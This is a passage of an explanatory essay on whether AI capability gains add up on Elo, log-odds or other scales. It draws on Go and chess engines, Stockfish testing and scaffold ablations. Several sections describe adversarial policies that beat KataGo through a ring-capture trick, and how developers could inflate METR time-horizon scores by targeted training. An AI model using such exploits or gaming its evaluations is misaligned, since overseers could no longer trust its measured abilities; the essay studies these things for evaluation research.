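Huang and colleagues compared these models using the answers of 11 language models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to 1,040 planning questions. The language models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked inside an agent program that kept notes in files. A compensatory model with two skills predicted held-out answers barely better than a model with a single ability (a loss of 0.353 compared with 0.357). The non-compensatory model's loss was 0.325, but its accuracy in predicting which answers would be right was only slightly higher, at 86.1% compared with 84.7%.

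One of the two skills seems to be working out which actions are possible and what they lead to, and it improved with larger models and step-by-step reasoning. The other skill concerns whether a goal can be reached at all, and it hardly improved. Huang and colleagues inferred both skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They didn't improve each skill separately and then combine the improvements, so their results support the two-skill structure but don't directly test whether the gains multiply.

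Multiplication also applies only to improvements in different skills. Suppose a task needs two skills, each available half the time, and two improvements each raise the same skill from 50% to 90%. If their effects add in log-odds within that skill, together they raise it to 98.8%. The other skill stays at 50%, so success on the task rises from 25% to 45% with one improvement and to 49% with both.

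Some improvements overlap more directly. A calculator and extra arithmetic training, for example, fix the same mistakes, so their combined gain is less than the sum of their separate gains. Others depend on each other, like Toolformer's tools and fine-tuning, and their combined gain is more than the sum. If the overlap or dependence is complete, the interaction is borderline nonremovable. Partial overlap or dependence usually produces a removable interaction, although the mechanism is just as real. Unlike total scores, records of which tasks each version solves and how it fails on the others can reveal the mechanism.

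These structures lead to very different forecasts from the same measurements. Suppose an evaluator knows only that the baseline succeeds 25% of the time and that each of two improvements alone raises this to 45%:

| How the improvements work | Scale on which the gains add | Forecast with both |
|---|---|---|
| They repair exactly the same faults | none | 45% |
| They strengthen alternative routes to success | logarithm of the failure rate | 60% |
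| They repair different faults, and each failed task has only one | percentage points | 65% |
| They raise a single ability that follows the logistic curve | log-odds | 67% |
| They strengthen separate skills that the task needs | log-probability | 81% |

A long task in which any one mistake is fatal resembles the last row, with many steps in place of two skills.

### Floors and ceilings

A scaffold that adds one unit of log-odds to every model will appear to help mid-range models most when gains are measured in percentage points, because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A model at 50% gains 23 points, while one at 5% gains only about 8. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls such an interaction "mechanical", because it comes only from the curve of the logistic function, and uses "conceptual" only for interactions that remain in log-odds.

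This distinction treats log-odds as the real scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues disagree, arguing that results on other plausible scales are no less valid when effects add in log-odds. In the two-skill example, the improvements still interact in log-odds, although neither changes the other's effect on the skill it targets.

Log-odds also don't correct for limits built into a test. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so a perfect system scores 90%. On the sound questions, a system scores 50%, either of two improvements alone raises this to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%, as adding log-odds gains predicts. The reported scores are 45%, 72% and 85%. Adding the log-odds gains from the reported scores would predict 89%, so the gains appear less than additive by about 65 Elo points. In multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses create a similar problem at low scores.

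Scores of exactly zero are worse, because their log-odds are minus infinity. If a baseline system fails 50 out of 50 tasks, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from zero to about 6%. For an improved version that succeeds 10% of the time, the gain is 96 Elo points if the baseline's true rate is 6%, and 818 if it is 0.1%. An evaluator can't say whether two gains add in log-odds when the size of each is this uncertain.

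Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend matching as one remedy, which means adjusting the conditions so that the groups start from the same level. To find out whether a scaffold helps strong models more than weak ones, an evaluator could give each model tasks that it solves about half the time, then add the scaffold and compare the gains. No model would then start near a floor or ceiling. But the strong models would be working on harder tasks, so the comparison would also depend on whether the scaffold works equally well on hard and easy tasks.

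### Choosing the scale on which gains add

Using a scale that removes an interaction is reasonable when knowledge of the task points to that scale in advance, as with log-probability for two independent skills. Such a scale can also be constructed from any table of results that passes the tests of conjoint measurement. But a scale chosen after seeing the combined result adds no evidence that the gains will combine the same way again. The scale that assigned 3 to the combined result of 41% could have been constructed to assign 3 to 99% instead, so it couldn't have predicted either result. To provide that evidence, the scale has to work on combinations that weren't used to construct it.

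The new scale may also no longer convert sensibly into chances of winning. If an improvement multiplies a player's chance of winning by 1.8, a chance of 60% becomes an impossible 108%. Even at lower chances, the same multiplier doesn't change the opponent's chance by a constant factor. Going from 25% to 45% reduces the opponent's chance by about a quarter, while going from 50% to 90% reduces it by four-fifths. Log-odds avoid both problems, since any gain leaves the chance below 100% and the opponent loses exactly as many units as the player gains. This is a good reason to use log-odds for ratings, but it doesn't make a player's improvements additive.

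A scale defined only at the measured results also makes thresholds hard to use. Suppose the combined system succeeds 50% of the time, and a developer has agreed to add safeguards at 70%. If the scale assigns 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four measured results, 70% lies somewhere above 3, but the measurements don't determine where. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether another one-point improvement would cross the threshold. The 70% threshold has a fixed position on a log-odds or percentage-point scale, though a forecast could still be wrong.

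Berrington de González and Cox warn against making effects additive by using a scale that is very hard to interpret, and they think removable interactions can matter. Researchers who studied asbestos and smoking wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. For that purpose, the useful scale was the number of extra cancers, whatever the biological mechanism. The results were consistent with smoking adding about the same absolute risk with or without asbestos, which suggested that a special programme was unnecessary. Similarly, someone who wants to know how many more cyberattacks would succeed if attackers combined two improvements needs the answer in percentage points, even if the gains add perfectly on a logarithmic scale.

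## Evidence from board games: search, handicaps and program parts

Developers of game-playing programs have measured improvements in Elo points for decades. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, can switch off one component, play 50,000 games and measure its contribution to within about 1.5 Elo points. Few AI evaluations come close to that precision. But a game is a single task with fixed rules, and the opponents are mostly other programs, often earlier versions of the same one. Adversarial policies that beat strong Go programs show that gains measured this way may not hold against unfamiliar opponents. These gains are also weak evidence about open-ended work.

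### The parts of AlphaGo

Later Go programs surpassed AlphaGo long ago, but its developers tested its parts in nearly every combination. The program searches a tree of possible moves, using a policy network to suggest which ones to explore. It judges the positions it reaches by averaging a value network's estimate with the results of rollouts, which play the game out to the end with fast, rough moves.

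Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, ran a tournament that included seven versions:

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes | no | no | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

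What each part adds, in Elo points, depends on what is already there:

| Part added | To one other part | To both other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 959 (rollouts) or 522 (value network) | 813 |
| Value network | 620 (rollouts) or 660 (policy network) | 474 |
| Rollouts | 899 (policy network) or 422 (value network) | 713 |

These gains don't add. Starting from rollouts alone, the policy network adds 959 points and the value network 620, which predicts a rating of 3036 for the full program. The actual rating is 146 points lower. Starting from the value network alone, the policy network adds 522 and rollouts add 422, which predicts 2599, and this time the actual rating is 291 points higher. (Starting from the policy network alone, the prediction is 186 points too high. But that version did no search at all, so each addition also switched the search on, and the sum counts the search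 twice.)

Hardware may explain some of the 146-point shortfall. Each version with a network and a search had eight GPUs, the chips that run the networks. Versions with one network used all eight for it, while the full program used two for its policy network and six for its value network. In a separate test, halving the full program's GPUs lowered its rating by only 40 points, so sharing them probably doesn't account for the whole shortfall.

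The ratings are also uncertain, because the full program won at least 95% of its games against the other versions, and win rates that high give imprecise ratings. Direct matches provide a partial check. With the value network alone, adding rollouts produced a version that won 71% of its games against the version without them (95% interval 36% to 92%), so rollouts added at most about 424 points. With the policy network also present, the version with rollouts won 99% (interval starting at 95%), so they added at least 511 points. These matches therefore support the more-than-additive result. The less-than-additive result is uncertain, because the version with the value network and rollouts won every game against the version with rollouts alone, which sets only a lower limit on the gain from adding the value network.

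The results of other direct matches differ greatly from what the ratings predict. The version with the value network and rollouts is rated 560 points above the policy network alone, which implies that it should win 96% of their games, but it won 52%. Against Crazy Stone, a commercial program, the version with the value network and rollouts won 80% of its games and the policy network alone won 8%. The cycle that Balduzzi and colleagues found among the value network, the policy network and Zen is less certain because the value network's 40% win rate against Zen has a confidence interval of 12% to 77%.

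Silver and colleagues also found crossovers, where the stronger of two networks without search was the weaker one with it. No change of scale can remove these reversals. One version of the policy network averaged its results over eight rotations and reflections of each position. Without search, it beat the standard network 69% of the time, but with search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the search had a fixed time for each move. In the other case, a policy network trained by playing against itself won more than 80% of games against one trained only to imitate human experts, but AlphaGo played better with the imitating network. Speed can't explain this result, because the two networks had the same structure. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players' moves are more varied, which gives the search more to explore.

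Search threads and GPUs show the opposite pattern, in which each adds little without the other. AlphaGo was rated 2203 with one search thread and eight GPUs, 2181 with 40 threads and one GPU, and 2890 with 40 threads and eight GPUs. Nobody reported a rating for one thread with one GPU, but the gains would be additive only if it were 1494. That is slightly below the rating of the policy network with no search, so the true figure is presumably higher and the combined gain more than additive.

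### Training and search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied how computation used for training and computation used for search during play, two advantages that can vary smoothly, affect performance in Hex. In this game, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks through self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and ran 1,024 games between each pair of snapshots he compared.

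On every board size, the best rating stayed flat until training computation passed a minimum, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, and flattened again at perfect play. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the minimum by four and the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

A slope of 500 points means that a player with twice its opponent's training computation should win about 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. He notes that almost the same thing happens in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws has odds of exactly 2 to 1. Two improvements that each multiply the number of draws would add exactly in log-odds, so the game illustrates one way Elo gains could be additive.

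Training and search can also substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training allowed about fifteen times less search at the same strength, until the search was down to a single position. A tenfold increase in search is therefore worth about 0.85 of a tenfold increase in training, or about 425 rating points at a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in training.

A constant exchange rate doesn't guarantee that the gains add. It means that training and search contribute to one total, and the rating then depends on that total. Here is what Jones's fitted line, with its flat ends, implies for three starting points:

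| Starting point | Ten times the training | Ten times the search | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the slope | +500 | +425 | +925 | +925 |
| Below the slope, by computation worth 300 points | +200 | +125 | +325 | +625 |
| 600 points below perfect play | +500 | +425 | +925 | +600 |

The same two improvements are additive in the middle, more than additive near the bottom and less than additive near the top. The real curves bend more gently than the fitted line, so the shift between these cases would be gradual.

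Jones was concerned that chains of opponents might have produced the pattern, so he also rated every player by its games against a single top player. The shape was similar, but the gain from a tenfold increase in training rose from about 510 points to 600. So the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the rating method, though the size of the gain does.

### Handicaps in Go and chess

Players used handicaps to measure advantages long before Elo ratings existed. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and in chess the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. If a handicap were worth the same number of Elo points to everyone, its value would add to the player's rating.

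The AlphaGo tournament gave three older programs four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under its rules. Crazy Stone's rating rose by 597 points (from 1929 to 2526), Zen's by 525 (1888 to 2413) and Pachi's by 458 (1298 to 1756), so the weakest program gained least. Three programs are a small sample, but larger records of human games show a similar pattern. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, compared rating systems with European tournament results from 2006 to 2015 and concluded that a stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels. He thought the American Go Association's assumption of about 270 points per stone at every level was clearly too high for weak players.

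The European system instead gives each handicap stone a fixed value in rating points. According to the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*, 100 points equal one traditional rank, and ranks determine the handicap. The Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview* describes a slight variant of the European method, which counts each handicap stone as 100 points and ignores games with more than six handicap stones.

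The European system keeps the stone at 100 points, so its win curve has to vary with player strength. An earlier version of its formula divided the rating gap by a number that fell from 200 for beginners to 70 for the best players, and treated the result as the log-odds of winning. A lead of 100 points then gave a 62% chance of winning near the bottom and 81% near the top. In ordinary Elo points, one rank was worth about 87 at the bottom and 248 at the top. Labelle thought even this range was too narrow to match the results.

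Chess has the same problem. Labelle fitted a curve to expert estimates and to matches played at odds:

Elo points per pawn = 26.59 × e^(rating / 1020)

On this curve, a pawn is worth about 86 rating points to players rated 1200, 230 at 2200 and 414 at 2800. A likely reason for the increase is that beginners lose pieces by accident so often that one pawn seldom decides the game. The curve is a rough fit based on few matches.

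One could rate chess players in pawns instead, by stretching the scale so that a pawn is always one unit. A player's level and a pawn handicap would then add by construction. But a lead of one unit would mean a 62% score among players rated 1200 and about 92% among those rated 2800. Stretching the scale this way removes the interaction between the handicap and the player's level, but a single curve could no longer convert rating gaps into chances of winning. A rating system can have both additive handicaps and a single curve only if the handicap is worth the same log-odds at every level.

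Combined handicaps show how much this choice can matter. In 2024 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman listed computer evaluations of 2.81 for a missing knight, 3.70 for a missing rook and 6.59 for both, so the evaluations almost exactly add. He also estimated how much stronger the opponent giving the handicap should be for a fair game against a player rated 1600: 349 Elo points for a knight, 488 for a rook and 1,155 for both, far above the sum of 837. These are one expert's estimates, but they are consistent, because a fair opponent is much stronger when giving both handicaps, and each piece is worth more Elo points against stronger players.

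### Tools, time and openings in Stockfish

Modern chess programs provide a cleaner test of a tool combined with a better model. An endgame tablebase is a file of exact results for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, which a program can consult during its search. Stockfish's *Useful data*, its developers' collected measurements, lists the gain from six-piece tablebases for successive versions, which was between 14 and 17 points for each version from 6 to 11. Version 12 introduced a neural network for judging positions, and the gain fell to 7 points. It was 11 in version 13, 7 in version 14 and 3 in version 15. In a test of version 17.1, the gain was only 1.3 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

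The new versions presumably learned to evaluate the endings that the tablebases cover, or to search them well enough, so the tablebases now correct few mistakes. The interaction is less than additive, since the tablebases lost nearly all of their value. Forecasts of total strength would still have been only slightly off, because the few points lost are small compared with the 170 to 220 that version 12 gained over version 11 in fast games.

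Extra thinking time is closer to additive. In one series of tests, 20% more time was worth between 28 and 39 points to every version from 5 to 17.1, with margins of error from 4 to 10 points. In another series, which used very fast games, the value of 20% more time fell by at most a third, from 33–38 points to about 25, while the program gained between 555 and 661 points, depending on the openings, from version 7 to version 15.

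Gains from larger amounts of computation add up less well. Running Stockfish on eight processor threads instead of one added 327 points in games with 10 seconds per player (plus a little for each move), but only 179 with 60 seconds. More threads and more time both let the program search further, and each extension of the search adds less than the one before. Searching to a depth of 8 instead of 7 added 191 points, while going from 17 to 18 added 52.

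The developers also played version 17 against version 14 at two speeds and from two sets of openings. One set was deliberately unbalanced, and the other consisted of ordinary three-move openings. In some matches version 14 had four times as long to think:

| Openings | Time per player | Version 17's lead with equal time | Its lead when version 14 has four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 42 |
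| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 88 |
| Ordinary | 10 seconds | 108 | 11 |
| Ordinary | 60 seconds | 72 | 19 |

With unbalanced openings, the upgrade gave the same gain at both speeds, so its gain added to the gain from extra time. With ordinary openings, the upgrade's gain was a third smaller in the longer games, probably because of draws. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and in the longer games 62% of these pairs ended level with ordinary openings, compared with 15% with unbalanced ones. Strong programs rarely lose from an even position, so a better program has little room to score more.

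This also affects gains stated as multiples of computation. Stockfish's developers calculated that version 14 needs about six times as long to match version 17 in the short games, and about sixteen times as long in the longer ones. (The sixteen appears to be an extrapolation, as eight was the largest multiple they listed.) With unbalanced openings, the Elo gain was nearly the same at both game lengths. The multiple grew because each extra second added fewer Elo points in the longer games. A compute-equivalent gain measured at one budget may therefore be wrong at another, even if the Elo gain is stable.

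Newer ratings show the same dependence on speed. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, leads Stockfish 12 by 227 points at the shortest time control and by 139 and 135 points at the two longer ones.

Even the gains between successive releases are hard to add up, because test conditions differ. The developers announced a lead of 36 points for Stockfish 15 over version 14, up to 50 for Stockfish 16 over version 15, and up to 46 for Stockfish 17 over version 16. These leads sum to at most 132 points, while direct matches between versions 14 and 17 put version 17 ahead by 72 to 165.

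### Adding up engine patches

Each Stockfish release contains many small code changes, or patches. The developers test proposed patches on Fishtest, a shared testing system, and later play the accumulated version against an older release. If the patches' gains were additive and each estimate were accurate, the gains of the accepted patches would sum to the total gain measured against the older release. According to Fishtest's FAQ, the measured total is typically smaller than that sum.

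Fishtest attributes this shortfall to selection. Each estimate has a large margin of error, and a patch is more likely to pass if it happened to be lucky, so the estimates are unbiased only when the average includes rejected patches. Some patches may also interfere with each other, since two patches tested at the same time against the same version have never been tested in combination.

For example, suppose that every proposed patch is truly worth 1 point, that estimates have a standard error of 2 points, and that a patch passes if its estimate is above 2. About 31% would pass, with an average estimate of 3.3 points. Ten accepted patches would appear to promise 33 points and deliver 10, even though their true gains add perfectly. (Fishtest's actual tests stop when the evidence is strong enough, so the numbers would differ, but the direction of the bias is the same.)

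The choice of openings also adds bias, because patches that suit the test openings are more likely to pass and may do worse with other openings. To measure a real interaction, developers would have to re-estimate the gain from each accepted patch in new games, under the conditions of the final match, and compare the sum of those estimates with the total. An AI developer who tries twenty scaffolds and reports the gain from the best one has the same problem, and needs to measure that gain again on new tasks before adding it to any others.

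## Preparation against one opponent or one test

A Stockfish patch that happens to suit the test openings adds more Elo points in games with those openings than in others. Preparation is a deliberate attempt to get this effect. In extreme cases, a player gains thousands of points against one opponent and none against most others, and it's unclear whether such a gain belongs on a general scale.

### Best response and exploitability

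The best possible preparation is what game theorists call a best response: a strategy that does at least as well as any other against one fixed opponent. A player's exploitability is how far its score falls below that of perfect play when it faces a best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average it over the two sides of a game. For one side it is:

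exploitability = v* − v(player, best response to player)

Here v is the player's expected score, and v* is the expected score that perfect play guarantees.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A perfect player chooses each move a third of the time and averages 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Against opponents who choose evenly among the moves, all three players average 0 and would get the same rating.

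Exploitability can also mislead. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They therefore suggest training a program to beat the player and measuring both how much training the program needs and how much it wins.

Their experiments also measure directly how much preparation helps, which is rare. They trained a weak program at Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, and matched it against a program that played almost perfectly. The near-perfect program won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because it did not exploit its opponent's particular mistakes. A program trained specifically against the weak one came within 7% of a best response. In Liar's Dice, near-perfect play already won 87% of the possible amount, so preparation could add much less.

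The best response to one opponent can do very badly against others. Always playing paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock, but it loses every game to someone who always plays scissors.

### A Go program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary networks to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They kept KataGo fixed and trained each adversary on games against it. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but during its search it could query KataGo's network for likely replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose, because a network that loses every game learns very little.

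Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified version. The modified KataGo scored 45.6% against the original. The rule therefore lowered KataGo's rating by about 30 Elo points in ordinary play and raised it by more than 2,000 against this one adversary.

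The second adversary was trained with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a more persistent weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo far stronger than any human.

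Ordinary players can easily beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the team also beat it.

Extra search, which helps against opponents in general, added much less than usual in these games. Wang and colleagues estimate that fifty times as much search adds about 834 points to an older KataGo network's rating. Against the adversary, KataGo gained about 460 points from roughly 2,400 times as much search (10 million positions per move instead of 4,096), and the adversary still won 72% of the games. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, and KataGo ran its largest searches on many parallel threads, which weakens its play somewhat, but the shortfall from the usual gain is very large. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions.

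### What rating would the adversary get?

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo would have a rating of about 4500 when searching 512 positions per move, on a scale where the top human had 3845. That is a conservative estimate for KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. They place other players on this scale using the European rating formula, which would put a 17-kyu player at about 770.

Suppose those ratings stay fixed, and the adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo and half of its games against 17-kyu players. Elo settles on the rating at which the adversary's predicted total score equals its actual total. The result depends on how often it meets each opponent:

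| Share of games against KataGo | Adversary's rating | Predicted wins against KataGo (actual 97%) | Predicted wins against 17-kyu players (actual 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 840 | 0% | 61% |
| 30% | 1180 | 0% | 92% |
| 40% | 4280 | 22% | 100% |
| 50% | 4480 | 47% | 100% |
| 90% | 4920 | 92% | 100% |

The adversary's rating jumps by about 3,100 points when KataGo's share of the games rises from 30% to 40%, although the adversary plays the same way. No single rating correctly predicts both its games against KataGo and its games against other opponents. A rating of 4480 would make the adversary a 97% favourite against the world's top professional, who would presumably beat it easily.

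In a real pool, the adversary's wins would also lower KataGo's rating, and its losses to beginners would raise theirs. The ratings would then be less accurate even for matches without the adversary.

### Defended Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring-shaped positions in its training. The old adversary soon lost all 50 games against one of the new versions, even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

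Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all of the defended programs at some level of search:

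| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gives KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
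| After nine rounds | ring, from the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. In the nine-round series, each new version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary and could still beat the earlier ones. But this didn't protect it from slightly different rings, which human players find no harder to handle. The new adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program.

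Search also helped the defended programs unevenly. Eight times as much search cut the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, a change of about 800 Elo points, but the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games against a much deeper search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions to 27% when it searched 65,536. The value of search and of a defence both depend on the attack, so neither adds a fixed number of points to KataGo's rating.

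### People who prepare for a program

People can learn the ring attack too. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead that a professional would almost never lose. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie claimed that deliberately clumsy play could beat today's best programs even with a nine-stone handicap, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). He described the trick on a livestream, so this is weaker evidence than the recorded games.

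Ordinary preparation is hard to measure in human play, because nobody can replay the match with an unprepared version of the same person. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, and lost the first. He said afterwards that an early move by KataGo had made everything he had prepared useless (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026).

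For the second game, Shin chose an opening that settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by four and a half points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 이 (2026) reported in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* that he also won the deciding game. The new plan may well have helped, but three games are too few to separate its effect from luck or from the practice he got in the first game.

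### Benchmarks as opponents

A published benchmark does not adapt when developers prepare for it. They can train a model on similar tasks or adjust a scaffold to suit the benchmark's format and scoring. If the score rises, a rating scale that gives each system a single ability number counts the whole rise as ability and predicts a gain on every other task.

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, argues that a developer could raise its model's METR time horizon by training on more cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering tasks. During 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. According to METR's published descriptions, most tasks of about this length are of those two types.

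According to the post, developers already have commercial reasons to train on these subjects, so the horizon may rise faster than ability at other kinds of work even if none of them is aiming at METR's chart. The opposite can also happen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of the six that take two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking, according to the post. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflects which subjects the longer tasks covered.

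A simplified calculation shows how much a few tasks could change an agent's measured horizon. Suppose that the 14 tasks each take a person two hours, that an agent solves seven of them, and that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7. The agent's horizon is then two hours. If targeted training lets it solve eight tasks, the horizon rises to about 2 hours 40 minutes. If it solves ten, the horizon rises to about five hours, even if the agent is no better at anything else. METR's real estimates also use shorter and longer tasks, which would usually reduce the effect.

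In the comments, a METR employee who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper disagreed with some of the post's claims but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main limitations. Another employee, speaking personally, responded to a separate claim that the steady exponential trend came from the logistic curve METR fits to the results, saying that a different curve also gave an exponential trend. The post's author largely accepted this and said that the choice of subjects was the more serious problem.

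These replies support the shape of the trend, but don't show how far the gains carry over to other subjects. The 14 tasks matter less now that leading models have passed the four-hour mark and METR has added longer tasks, but developers can target any new set once they know what it contains.

The post shows that targeting would be easy but doesn't measure how much of any model's gain came from it. An evaluator could measure this by testing the model before and after training on three sets of tasks: the benchmark, new tasks of the same types, and unrelated tasks. If the gains were 200, 150 and 20 Elo points respectively, 20 points would be general, another 130 would apply only to tasks of those types, and the remaining 50 would apply only to the benchmark.

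### A separate term for each pair

One solution is to give preparation its own term in the rating formula:

logit P(i beats j) = r_i − r_j + c_ij

Here r is a player's general rating, in log-odds, and c_ij is i's extra advantage against j in particular. Any such advantage for i is an equal disadvantage for j, so c_ji = −c_ij. For the Go adversary, the general rating would be about 770 Elo points and the extra term against KataGo about 4,360. These values would fit the results of both kinds of match in the earlier table, and losses to the adversary would no longer lower KataGo's rating.

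This makes it clear where a gain belongs. An improvement that helps against everyone goes into r, and preparation for one opponent goes into c, where it affects only games against that opponent. The drawback is the number of terms. A pool of 20 players has 190 pairs, and if each pair has a free term, the formula can fit any result but can't predict a match between players who have never met. (The disc method and multidimensional Elo avoid this by describing all the pairs with a few numbers per player.)

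A deeper objection is that there is no sharp line between preparation and skill. Chess players who study the openings that most of their opponents use are both preparing and getting better at chess. Consider a player who prepares for some of the 20 opponents in a pool and gains 400 points against each of them. If the general rating is the player's average log-odds across the pool, it rises by 20 points when the preparation covers one opponent, 200 when it covers ten, and 400 when it covers all 20. The extra term against each of those opponents is then 380, 200 and 0 points respectively. Removing opponents the player hasn't prepared for would also make more of the gain count as skill, even though the player would play no differently.

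Some developers deliberately use preparation against particular opponents in training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, trained in a league that included exploiters, agents whose task was to find weaknesses in the others. The main agents trained against these exploiters so that preparing for many awkward opponents would make them stronger in general. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a later method, MAESTRO, that varies the opponent and the environment together. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents may be more robust than having a program play only against itself, though it takes more computation.

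In Go, the ring attack falls between preparation for one opponent and general skill. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those win rates are low, but a 17-kyu player would have essentially no chance against either. The attack seems to work on a family of programs that learned by playing against themselves, so a single term for the family would describe it better than a separate term for each program. Human players have used the attack against several of these programs, but it's of no use against other people.

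More training doesn't necessarily make preparation broader. At first, the adversary that tricked KataGo into passing won more than 90% of its games against both the final version of KataGo and an earlier one. As it trained further against the final version, it kept beating that version, but its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%. Tests against the final version alone would have missed this drop. To count a gain as general, an evaluator needs to measure it against opponents or tasks that weren't used in the preparation.

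## Controlled experiments on scaffold parts and models

Gains from scaffolds need to be checked for generality, just as gains from preparation do. In 2026 several researchers tested this by varying scaffolds and models, some much more precisely than others.

### What removing one part at a time misses

Developers often test a scaffold by ablation. They remove one part, measure the change in score, then put the part back and remove the next. With five parts, this takes six measurements, including one of the full scaffold.

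Suppose a search tool and a memory each raise a model's success rate from 20% to 40%, and using both also gives 40% because they fix the same failures. Removing either part from the full scaffold changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lowers the rate by 20 points. Now suppose that neither part helps alone, but the pair raises the rate from 20% to 40%. Removing either part lowers the rate by 20 points, so the ablation seems to show that each part adds 20 points, although the pair adds only 20 in total.

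Adding one part at a time to the bare model errs in the opposite direction, giving an estimate of 60% when the parts overlap and no gain when they work only together. A factorial experiment avoids both errors by measuring each part's effect with and without the others. However, each extra part doubles the number of combinations to test, so five parts require 32 and ten require 1,024.

Some experiments save money by running only a chosen half of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, did this with four parts they added to Claude Code to help it write input files for a program that simulates underground rock and fluids. Their eight combinations give each part's average effect without distortion from interactions between two parts. But the design mixes the interaction between any two parts with the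 interaction between the other two, so the results can't show which pair is responsible.

They also ran a ninth combination outside the chosen half, which allows a small test of additivity. Adding up the average effects predicts a score of 0.923 for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across three runs. The prediction was close, but the test was easy because the bare agent already scored 0.910 on these tasks and three of the four parts changed the score by about 0.01 or less on average.

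### All 32 combinations of five parts

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran the full factorial experiment. The five parts were blocks of instructions in the model's prompt:
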